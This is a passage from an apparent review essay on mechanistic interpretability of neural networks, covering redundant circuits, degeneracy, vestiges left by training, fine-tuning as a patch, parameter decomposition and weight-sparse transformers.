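In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-2 and sentences like the one about Mary and John, but reached a different conclusion. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name every time while all other connections were switched off. They shared only 96 connections, about 4% of their combined total. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are present and active in the model during normal operation.

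The overlap of 96 connections is small, but about twice the 46 or so that random circuits of these sizes would share. More importantly, the two circuits do not behave like independent mechanisms. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, 93% of the second circuit's connections remained, yet the model chose the right name only 46% of the time. Removing the second circuit had almost the same effect. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive. Either way, the model doesn't have a complete spare mechanism that keeps working when the other fails.

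Further searches suggest that the circuits share a core. Over 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits averaged about 930 connections, and only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 connections alone gave over 90% accuracy, so the circuits had much more in common than their overlap suggests. Chen and colleagues instead see the small overlap as a sign that there is no common mechanism.

The researchers then reduced the 11 connections to three, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and a single attention head to the output. This chain was right 86.7% of the time on its own, but it may not be how the full model does the task. The head, which McDougall and colleagues had already studied, mainly lowers the scores of words that have appeared in the text. In the isolated chain, it receives no information about where to attend, so it attends equally to every position. "John"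 appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers the score of "John" more. Counting names in this way would give the right answer without any of the heads that copy "Mary".

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so Chen and colleagues conclude that none is essential. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. Since removing one connection already disables the chain, the damage from removing two must involve other things these connections do. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They succeeded only after dividing the sentences into two groups by the order of the names.

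Both studies show that a circuit found by a search is one of many that would pass the same tests, but not that a model has several independent mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results would look much the same if one mechanism contained many sufficient subsets. To tell which is true, an experimenter would have to ablate the candidate circuits separately and together, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers and their backups.

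### Spares, sails and brakes

Biologists distinguish spare copies from degeneracy, in which structurally different parts can perform the same function. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares spare copies to a boat's twin engines, and degeneracy to a boat's sails and oars, which can both move the boat but suit different conditions.

*Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives the example of the pyloric rhythm, which a small group of nerve cells generates in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Two simulated networks with completely different ion channels and synapses produced the same pattern of activity, and recordings from animals showed the same rhythm despite differences in structure. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy occurs throughout biology and is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it.

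The backup heads do more than duplicate the main name movers, since they also copy names in texts where the main name movers do not. This kind of partial overlap, called degeneracy, need not be clumsy. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that parallel mechanisms can make a language model more robust and accurate, and that they should not automatically count as a defect. Greater accuracy is useful even if nobody ablates the model, while robustness to ablation is not. The backup heads would be a kludge if a single head could copy names equally well in all these texts, but nobody has shown that one could.

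Degeneracy could also lead to the kind of dependence that constructive neutral evolution describes. Like the trypanosomes' guide RNAs, a backup head might start as surplus and allow the main heads to weaken until the network depended on both. The self-repair experiments show that finished models have this surplus, but not that it leads to dependence.

Counterweights could resemble evolution's kludges more closely, because they work against other parts of the same network. But good designs often have opposing parts too, such as the muscles that bend and straighten an arm, or a car's accelerator and brake. A counterweight is like the giraffe's fast nerve fibres only if it makes up for a fault that training could have avoided by building the core differently.

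Networks sometimes use one mechanism for several versions of a job. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. Language models are known to represent the months on a circle with 12 positions. A designer might have used that circle for the sum, but Llama sends the months through its general-purpose adder, much like the reuse of existing parts that Jacob called tinkering.

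## Does training leave leftovers and patch over earlier mechanisms?

A finished network contains no record of the order in which its parts developed, so researchers can't tell from it whether a part that counteracts another was added later as a patch, or whether an idle part once had a use. This is why Naomi Saphra has argued since 2023 for studying a network's training as well as the finished network.

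### What a finished network cannot show

Saphra's essay in The Gradient includes an example from her own research. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times from different random starting points, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. Training runs might have become trapped in these clusters, or one cluster might have contained slower runs that would have reached the other in time. Checkpoints saved during training supported the first explanation for models at the centre of a cluster, which became more closely tied to it as training continued, though some other models did move to the better cluster.

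Saphra went further in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, saying that without understanding a model's origins, you don't understand why anything in it works. This seems too strong. A network's current weights determine what it does with any input, so experiments on the finished network can in principle establish what each part contributes. Training history is necessary only for claims about origins, such as the claim that a part is a leftover or a patch.

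For other claims, a network's training history is useful extra evidence. Saphra points out that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear at about the same time in training. Saphra also accepts that some simple claims don't need this evidence, and that watching a network develop is no substitute for experiments.

Saphra shows that researchers could mistake a vestige for a working part, but only suggests, by analogy with the human tailbone, that networks contain vestiges. In support, Saphra notes that language models behave very differently early in training, when they rely mostly on the last few words. However, behaviour can change without leaving a vestige. Evidence is also hard to get, because companies rarely release checkpoints of their large models and even more rarely release several training runs. Most of the studies that follow therefore use small networks.

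### Neurons that matter mostly at the start

Saphra's main example in the interview is neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats. Saphra said that networks perform better if training prevents these neurons from forming, even though the neurons look important.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the timing matters. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, for 90 passes through the ImageNet collection. They scored each neuron's selectivity as (*m* − *r*)/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is its average activity for the class that activates it most and *r* is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else would score 0.5.

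Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data. In the early and middle layers, it then fell quickly over the next few passes, but not to zero. Ablating the most selective neurons in these layers generally did more damage early in training than later, though the pattern was weak in one of the three groups of layers. In the last layers, which produce the classification, selectivity stayed high and the selective neurons remained important.

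The researchers then added a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. A strong penalty from the beginning made the network clearly less accurate, while the same penalty from the second pass onwards had little effect. Saphra's statement in the interview fits earlier experiments that used milder penalties and smaller networks, but these results qualify it. When the researchers applied the penalty from the beginning and lifted it after a few passes, the network recovered, though this took more than 20 passes.

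Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons give the network a crude shortcut early in training. At that stage the early and late layers represent pictures in similar ways, so the late layers can use class signals directly from the early ones. The researchers call the selective neurons that remain at the end of training a vestige.

The description is nearly right, but ablating these neurons at the end of training still does some damage, although less than ablating random neurons does. The late penalty doesn't show that they are useless either, because the network had more than 80 passes to adjust to it. Averages over whole layers also can't show whether the selective neurons at the end are the same ones that helped at the beginning.

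### Attention that follows grammar

Another candidate comes from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. When the hidden word is a verb, for example, one head may attend to its subject and another to its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) asked whether BERT needs this pattern or merely happens to develop it.

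Among 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with more syntactic attention did not have a lower error or a better command of grammar. Checkpoints saved during training, however, suggested that syntactic attention does matter. It appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, as the error began to fall steeply. Soon afterwards the model became much better at telling correct sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" from incorrect ones such as "These patients do respect himself".

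To test whether the attention caused the improvement, the researchers changed the training objective to

error + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. The grammar scores below are the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the correct sentence, so guessing would give 50%.

| Syntactic attention | Error, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Error, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
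|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training did lasting damage to the model's grammar, so syntactic attention, or something closely connected with it, contributes to grammatical ability. But on a set of broader language tasks, the suppressed model scored 73% after 300,000 steps, against 74% for the ordinary model, so it had evidently learned other ways to do those tasks.

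Brief suppression gave a small advantage at first. Chen and colleagues think the suppression let the model learn a competing strategy, which uses words from further away regardless of grammar. The advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

When suppression lasted longer, the competing strategy normally took hold about 6,000 steps into the run. If the researchers lifted the penalty during that change, the model was worse on every measure at 100,000 steps than if they lifted it earlier or later. If they lifted it well afterwards, the damage was limited, but what the network had already learned prevented the sudden rise in syntactic attention that BERT normally shows. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning similarly influenced the skull networks.

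This is good evidence that a network's history can shape its mechanisms, but it does not show that syntactic attention is a leftover. No run began suppressing it only after the grammatical abilities had formed, so the experiment leaves open whether the finished model still needs it. An earlier study found that pruning syntactic heads from a trained model did more harm than pruning other heads, which suggests that trained models do need syntactic attention.

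### An ability that appears and fades

Sometimes a network acquires an ability and then loses it while its training error keeps falling. One such ability is in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2023) gave transformers eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters and asked for the label of a ninth picture. The prompt always included other examples of the ninth character, so the network could copy the label from them. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise it.

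To see which method a network was using, the researchers replaced the labels in the prompt with 0 and 1, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test first rose, then gradually fell as the networks came to rely on memorisation. The ability to use labels from the prompt faded in networks of different depths and with several kinds of data. An earlier study missed the decline because its training runs ended before the ability peaked.

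The sequence is roughly the reverse of grokking, in which a general method replaces a memorised table. Weight decay favours the general method in both cases. With a moderate L2 penalty, in-context learning persisted for as long as the researchers trained the model. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, which plainly retain in-context learning. They suggest that ordinary language delays its disappearance because it contains many different words, most of them rare.

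A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), examined what remains inside the network after the ability has gone. It used a transformer with only two layers of attention and prompts with two labelled characters. For example, character X might have the label 24 throughout training and Y the label 25. The researchers then swapped the two labels in the prompt and asked for X's label. A network that reads the pairing from the prompt answers 25, while one that uses the label it learned in training answers 24. The network answered 25 early in training and 24 by the end.

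Its final method still relied partly on the prompt. It remembered which label belonged to X, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. The heads in the second layer found the label and copied it to the output, and they had also done the copying for in-context learning. When the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the networks behaved almost exactly as before, except for checkpoints from the very start of training. The method had changed in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous item to attending to the current position.

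So training left none of the old ability's circuit idle. It put half of the circuit to a new use and changed the function of the other half, much as evolution turned pouches of the gullet into lungs.

A simplified model may explain why the network didn't keep both methods. Let *a* be the part that only in-context learning needs, *d* the part that only the final method needs, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ the errors of the two methods, which share their other parts. The total to minimise is

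(*E*₁ + μ)*E*₂ + α|*a*|²|*d*|².

In this model, in-context learning requires learning fewer numbers, so *E*₁ falls first. Because μ is above zero, improving the final method can still lower the total. Once *E*₂ reaches zero, only the last term remains, and the only way training can remove it without harming the final method is to shrink *a* to zero. The model reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning, but it assumes the competition between *a* and *d* rather than deriving it from how transformers work. If the assumption is right, a leftover that competes with a working part will disappear even without weight decay.

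The final circuit looks clumsy in one respect, because it depends heavily on both layers even though a single-layer transformer can learn the same method. When the second layer's heads were cut off from the information they use to decide where to attend, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5% (guessing would give 50%). In-context learning does need two layers, so it would be a natural explanation.

Another experiment makes this less certain. When the researchers trained a network on data where in-context learning was useless, its second layer was still suitable for in-context learning for a while. A two-layer network may therefore take this route even if it never had the earlier ability, in which case the detour would result from how the method is learned rather than being left over from in-context learning.

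### What happens to early features

These studies each follow one mechanism, but Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed tens of thousands of features in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a crosscoder on one middle layer of each model, using 32 snapshots from the first step of training to the last, step 143,000. A crosscoder describes the activity in all the snapshots with a single list of features, but gives each feature a separate direction and strength in every snapshot. A strength near zero means the feature is absent at that point.

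Most features showed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted. Most of these later features were in more than 60% of the snapshots. Because 20 of the 32 snapshots came from before step 10,000, even a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and never vanished would be in only 21 of them, or 66%. Most features that training creates therefore seem to survive almost to the end.

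Features change as training continues. Around step 1,000, most turned so sharply that their new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones. They then turned slowly enough that their final directions still resembled the ones they had just after that sharp turn. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia models after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens (word fragments) of training and also found large changes. Simple or uninterpretable features faded, while detectors for grammatical categories appeared and grew stronger.

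The features that are present in the untrained network and then fade are not vestiges, because random weights produced them and nobody has shown that they ever helped. The lasting features are not necessarily vestiges either, since most may still be useful. Better candidates are the features that the smaller model uses to choose "are" in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Ge and colleagues found that features for plural nouns developed first and that features marking the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" came later. Three different features contributed most to the choice at different times in training. A feature that once contributed most would be a vestige if it were still present but no longer contributed to anything. The published results show only that the features' relative importance changed.

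### Fine-tuning as a patch

Developers rarely use a language model straight after pre-training, its main stage of training. They first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, usually in smaller steps. Fine-tuning is the easiest place to look for patches because researchers know which training came first.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter "a" and 0.1% for "b". The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count "b", using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding 1.

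The fine-tuned models seem to have done something like this. They failed on strings without the planted pattern, and they appeared to have lost the ability to count "a". But when fine-tuning had used small steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a "wrapper". It counts as a patch because it came later and hid the old behaviour without destroying it. It is also a kludge, since a designer would have counted "b" directly. But the researchers had planted the pattern that made the shortcut possible, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning produces such shortcuts.

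They also tested models that write short children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned models that had learned to write plot twists to avoid them, then reversed the fine-tuning and measured how quickly the twists returned. The fairest comparison is between two fine-tuned models and a control model that had never seen twists in pre-training, because all three started the reversal with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 44% and 56%, and the control 31%. After 300 steps, they had reached 81% and 69%, and the control 44%. Something useful for writing twists had survived the fine-tuning, though faster relearning doesn't prove that the whole mechanism was intact. In the other four fine-tuned models, between 31% and 69% of stories still had twists before the reversal, so the fine-tuning had hardly worked.

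Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, can have a similar result. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that one common method of preference training bypasses an ability the model learned in pre-training and leaves it in place.

Fine-tuning sometimes strengthens an existing circuit, and many of the changes it makes are neither patches nor replacements. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to complete a span of years with an end date later than the start date. The model improved, but its circuit remained much the same, and an important attention head still attended to the starting year. *Many Biases, One Circuit* reviews other work, which found that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking objects in a story, and that models learned to rely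 more on the text they were given largely by reusing existing mechanisms.

### When further training rewrites the old mechanism

Small steps and familiar tasks may make fine-tuning look more superficial than it often is. In the letter-counting experiments, larger steps were more likely to damage the original ability. Jain and colleagues also set a transformer's weights by program so that it attended only to the letter "a". After they fine-tuned it to count "b", it usually still attended to "a". Its attention changed only when the steps were large and the training strings had no planted pattern, so that counting "a" did not help.

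Whether fine-tuning creates new mechanisms also depends on the task. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) observes that fine-tuning mainly enhances existing mechanisms when the model can already do the task. It therefore studies tasks where fine-tuning clearly improves performance, and finds that new circuits emerge. The connections between components changed more than the set of components did, so a model can form a new mechanism largely from existing parts.

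The training method also affects how much of the earlier mechanism survives. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning reorganised the original circuit broadly and made a small set of attention heads critical. At peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit. But it too lost more of that circuit as the model improved at the new task, so both methods changed the original mechanism rather than only adding to it.

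Later training may erode even a mechanism that fine-tuning has only hidden. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. When one of its outputs had gone silent, adjusting a single number partly restored it, because the signal was still there but too weak to cross the output's threshold. Training only the other outputs could weaken the hidden signal, because it interfered with theirs. This resembles the competition in the model of in-context learning, where a part that interferes with a working method shrinks to nothing. It also suggests that a patch is most likely to keep an old mechanism intact when little training follows.

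### Has anyone found a true vestige?

A component is a true vestige if it is still present and ablating it hurt performance at an earlier checkpoint but no longer does. The table applies this test to the candidates above and to two from the networks that perform modular addition.

| Candidate | Useful earlier? | Useless now? | Still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-selective neurons | Yes | Not entirely | In part |
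| Syntactic attention in BERT | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Second-layer heads from in-context learning | Yes | No, they have a new use | Yes |
| Features of the untrained network | No sign of it | Unknown | Fading |
| Abilities hidden by fine-tuning | Yes | Untested | Yes |
| Unused sixth frequency in modular addition | Untested | Nearly | Yes |
| Doubled circles in the "pizza" networks | Conjectured | Nearly | Yes |

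None of the seven cases passes the test. Of the cases with evidence from early training, the class-selective neurons come closest. Abilities hidden by fine-tuning might pass, but the known examples are doubtful because the models may still use the older mechanism. The model that counts "b" by adding 1 still needs its old counter for "a", and a model that avoids plot twists may need to recognise them.

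The count may be low partly because nobody has run the full test on most of these candidates. It would be easy to run on the two arithmetic networks, because they take little time to retrain and an experimenter could ablate the frequency or the circles at every stage. The subject–verb features in Pythia would be a more realistic case, and the snapshots needed to test them are already public.

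## Can a tangled network still be understood?

An experimenter has to decide what counts as a part of a network before testing whether that part is a vestige or a patch. Most experiments ablate neurons or attention heads, because people build networks out of these, but training may divide the network's computation into different units. A network may therefore look tangled because it is orderly but viewed in the wrong units, as superposition implies, or because its mechanism has no short description in any units.

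### Wrong units or no short description?

A million digits that look random could be the digits of π or the results of a million throws of a ten-sided die. A short program can produce the digits of π, so anyone who recognises them can replace the list with a few lines of code, but nothing will shorten the list of throws. Someone who has failed to find a short program can't tell which kind of list they have. Similarly, researchers who can't make sense of a network can't tell whether it has a simple description they haven't found or no simple description at all.

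The two explanations predict different results as methods improve. If the units are the problem, better units should make it possible to reproduce an output with fewer parts. The same parts should turn up in many texts, and the list of parts should eventually stop growing. If the mechanism has no short description, short accounts will always be inaccurate, and stricter tests will keep revealing parts that those accounts left out. A network can also be somewhere in between, with parts that are easy to read but far too many of them at work at once.

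A kludge makes the description of a network longer than the task requires. A long description is not necessarily a sign of a kludge, because some tasks require one. A network that can name the capital of every country has to store about 200 facts, however good its design.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) created a case in which the right units are known. They trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its five MLP layers had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active in each layer could pass anything on at each position in the text. This forced the neurons to specialise. To measure how readable the neurons were, they had another language model describe when a neuron was active and then use the description to sort new examples into active and silent ones. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary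 model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers then trained an ordinary, denser layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the imitation mixed about 150 of the readable neurons. Somebody who saw only the imitation would find neurons with no clear meaning, even though the sparse layer does the same job with much more readable ones. An orderly computation can therefore look tangled when it is studied in the wrong units. But the researchers had created the order themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks contain it.

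Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether standard tools could recover the sparse layer's neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. A transcoder also uses a few features at a time, but it learns to imitate the layer's calculation from input to output. They gave both tools the correct number of features. On average, the direction a neuron writes to had a similarity of 0.47 to the closest autoencoder feature and 0.71 to the closest transcoder feature, where 1 is a perfect match. If these tools recover known units only roughly, their failure to find tidy units in an ordinary network is weak evidence that the network has none.

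Individual neurons may also be better units of analysis than many researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

### Taking the weights apart

Autoencoders describe a network's activity, and transcoders replace its layers with new ones. In May 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues) presented adversarial parameter decomposition, a method that divides up the network's weights instead.

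A layer's weights form matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind of matrix, a rank-one matrix, has a single direction **v** that it reads from and a single direction **u** that it writes to. It measures how far the input **x** points along **v** and outputs that multiple of **u**. For example, if **v** is (1, −1) and **u** is (0, 2), an input of (5, 3) gives 5 − 3 = 2, so the output is 2 × (0, 2) = (0, 4). The method writes every weight matrix as a sum of such parts,

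*W* ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + **u**₃**v**₃ᵀ + …,

and a remainder makes up any difference. There may be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the parts can correspond to features in superposition.

Any matrix can be divided up like this in endless ways, so a training procedure has to select one. A second network scores each part at every position in the text, where 1 means the part is necessary there and 0 means it is not. The procedure penalises high scores to minimise the number of parts counted as necessary. It also penalises parts that are necessary very often, which makes it less likely to combine unrelated jobs in one part.

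The last step tests the scores by ablation. The model's output should stay the same when the researchers set a part with a score of 0 to any strength between none and full, together with any combination of the other unnecessary parts. They choose some combinations at random and use optimisation to search for the ones that change the output most. The procedure then adjusts the parts and their scores to reduce the change in output.

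Testing combinations matters because parts can cancel each other. Suppose one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a simpler test would discard them, but removing only one changes the score by 5, so the stricter test keeps them. A fault and its patch would cancel in the same way. A method that removes all the apparently unnecessary parts together could therefore make a kludgy network look clean.

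Without the stricter test, the procedure could produce a separate part for every training text, each of which reproduced the right output for that text alone. These parts would amount to a table of answers and show nothing about how the model works. The stricter test also prevents this, because the parts for other texts may be switched on at the same time, and they would spoil the output.

### How many parts a prediction needs

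Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 parts for the model's 24 weight matrices, and the method used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of those 10,000 parts, or 2%, at each position in a text.

The table shows how well different selections of parts predict new text. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it had the same error.

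| Parts switched on | Prediction error | Equivalent training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary parts, and the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Necessary parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

With only the necessary parts, the model typically gives the correct next word fragment about 79% of the probability that the full model gives it. The parts therefore capture much of the model's behaviour but lose most of the improvement from the later stages of training.

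The decomposition also fails when the search for harmful combinations runs longer. After 20 steps, the predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.83, compared with about 67 when all the decomposed weights are set to zero. The divergence was 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Some parts that count as unnecessary therefore matter a great deal in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that nobody should demand complete robustness, because a long enough search can exploit random noise in otherwise idle circuits, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

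The number of parts is better evidence that the method has found suitable units. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many parts, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, counting those active at least once per million word fragments. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. One would expect a stable count if the parts belong to the model, although the method's own penalties also affect how finely it divides the weights.

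### One mechanism in several heads

The decomposition also shows that attention heads that might look like duplicates can share a mechanism. A head's attention depends on comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. Several heads in one layer of this model attend to the previous word, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single query part and a single key part produce this behaviour in all of them. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other query parts made no visible difference.

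The heads seem to collect mostly different information from the previous word, though the evidence for this is weak. If they do, they are several channels of one mechanism, and counting heads would overestimate how much of the network is redundant.

Some untidiness remains in the new units. Another query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and works with two key parts. One key part responds to "it" and the other to "there", "here" and "it", so the two overlap. The detector for "it" also often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers suspect that a better model would have better detectors, but they don't know whether a model this small has the capacity for them. This untidiness may be a mild kludge in the network itself rather than a result of the choice of units.

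### Six parts or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest parts of the model that would still predict "her" with all the others turned off. Six were enough, and they raised the probability to 0.895. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" by predicting a pronoun. The same six parts also predicted "her" after "The lady lost".

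This explanation is short and simple but badly incomplete. When the researchers switched on the most harmful combination of the other parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such combinations kept 150 parts, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. The extra parts probably matter because the six don't suppress pathways that would predict other words.

These results give some support to both explanations of the tangle. For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 parts, including 95 of the princess parts at the same positions. This overlap suggests that the units are sensible. But the number of parts for one short word rose from six to 150 under a stricter test, as one would expect if the mechanism has no very short description. Each part consists of either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, and the researchers did not try to understand all 150 parts together. Their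 diagrams also show only how strongly one part influences another on a particular text, so nobody could use them to calculate the model's answer.

### Rewriting one part by hand

If the parts are real mechanisms, it should be possible to change what one of them does. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)" and ":-(". They found six parts in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. In one of these parts, they kept the direction it reads from and replaced the direction it writes to with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

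They compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. They also acknowledge that they picked emoticons because the model had a few parts devoted to them. So the edit shows that one well-chosen part does roughly what its description implies, but not that most parts are as easy to change or that understanding a part gives better edits than ordinary training.

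The study used a small model, with roughly 360 to 1,800 times fewer parameters than the models that Han and colleagues divided into domains of reasoning. Its four layers leave little room for long chains of steps, and closing brackets is one of the few tasks it does well. The study therefore can't show whether the number of parts per word levels off in larger models, or whether abilities that small models lack, such as solving a hard mathematical problem, can be divided into parts as easily.

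### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can try to prevent the tangle during training instead of untangling a finished network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

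They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as possible, fixing the removed components at their average activity. At the same level of performance on the tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

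The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections, and Gao and colleagues could describe every connection. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

Another circuit, which determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two, shows that a readable mechanism can still be a kludge. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. A designer would have counted the brackets or corrected the average for length.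 Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method, though other methods could also fail on long lists.

Sparse models with readable circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models had a better balance between circuit size and prediction quality.

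Some of this inefficiency is an engineering problem, since many neurons stop working during training and computers handle dense matrices more efficiently. But it also suggests that the tangle in ordinary networks is useful. Korznikov and colleagues' readable model similarly needed eight times as many MLP neurons as an ordinary one with the same error. Packing several jobs into the same weights may make a network harder to understand but still be a good use of limited space, in which case it isn't a kludge.

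### Do sparse models explain ordinary ones?

A readable model is of limited use if ordinary models work differently. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activity at every layer between a sparse model and an existing dense model. Training rewarded good predictions, including when some layers came from the sparse model and others from the dense one.

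The researchers then changed a readable signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. When they altered the signal for the type of quotation mark in a string that began with a double one, the dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single one. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, the change also had the right effect, but a weaker one. The results come from four-layer models and two simple tasks, and the researchers call them preliminary. They show that the two models represent some information in translatable ways, but not that both models use the same steps.

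### Small circuits can mislead

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated part of this work using simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits, clearly on two of three tasks and less clearly on the third. But the method of extracting circuits could also find circuits that the model does not use. When the researcher applied it to a nonsensical task, answering "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, about 30 components were enough for over 95% accuracy. The sensible task, choosing "she" or "he", took about ten.

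In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. During extraction, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name. Many of the 77 successful runs found only this shortcut. These circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%.

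The replication set removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activity. Using the average may give larger but more faithful circuits. The criticism also concerns the extraction method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. The problem resembles the one with the six princess parts, since a search for the smallest circuit can find one that works because everything that would interfere with it has been removed.

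Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic's researchers have used to trace calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, can also mislead. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with known steps, that a transcoder can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same results. When a transcoder shows many parallel rules, the network's own calculation might therefore be more orderly.

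### Reading single weights

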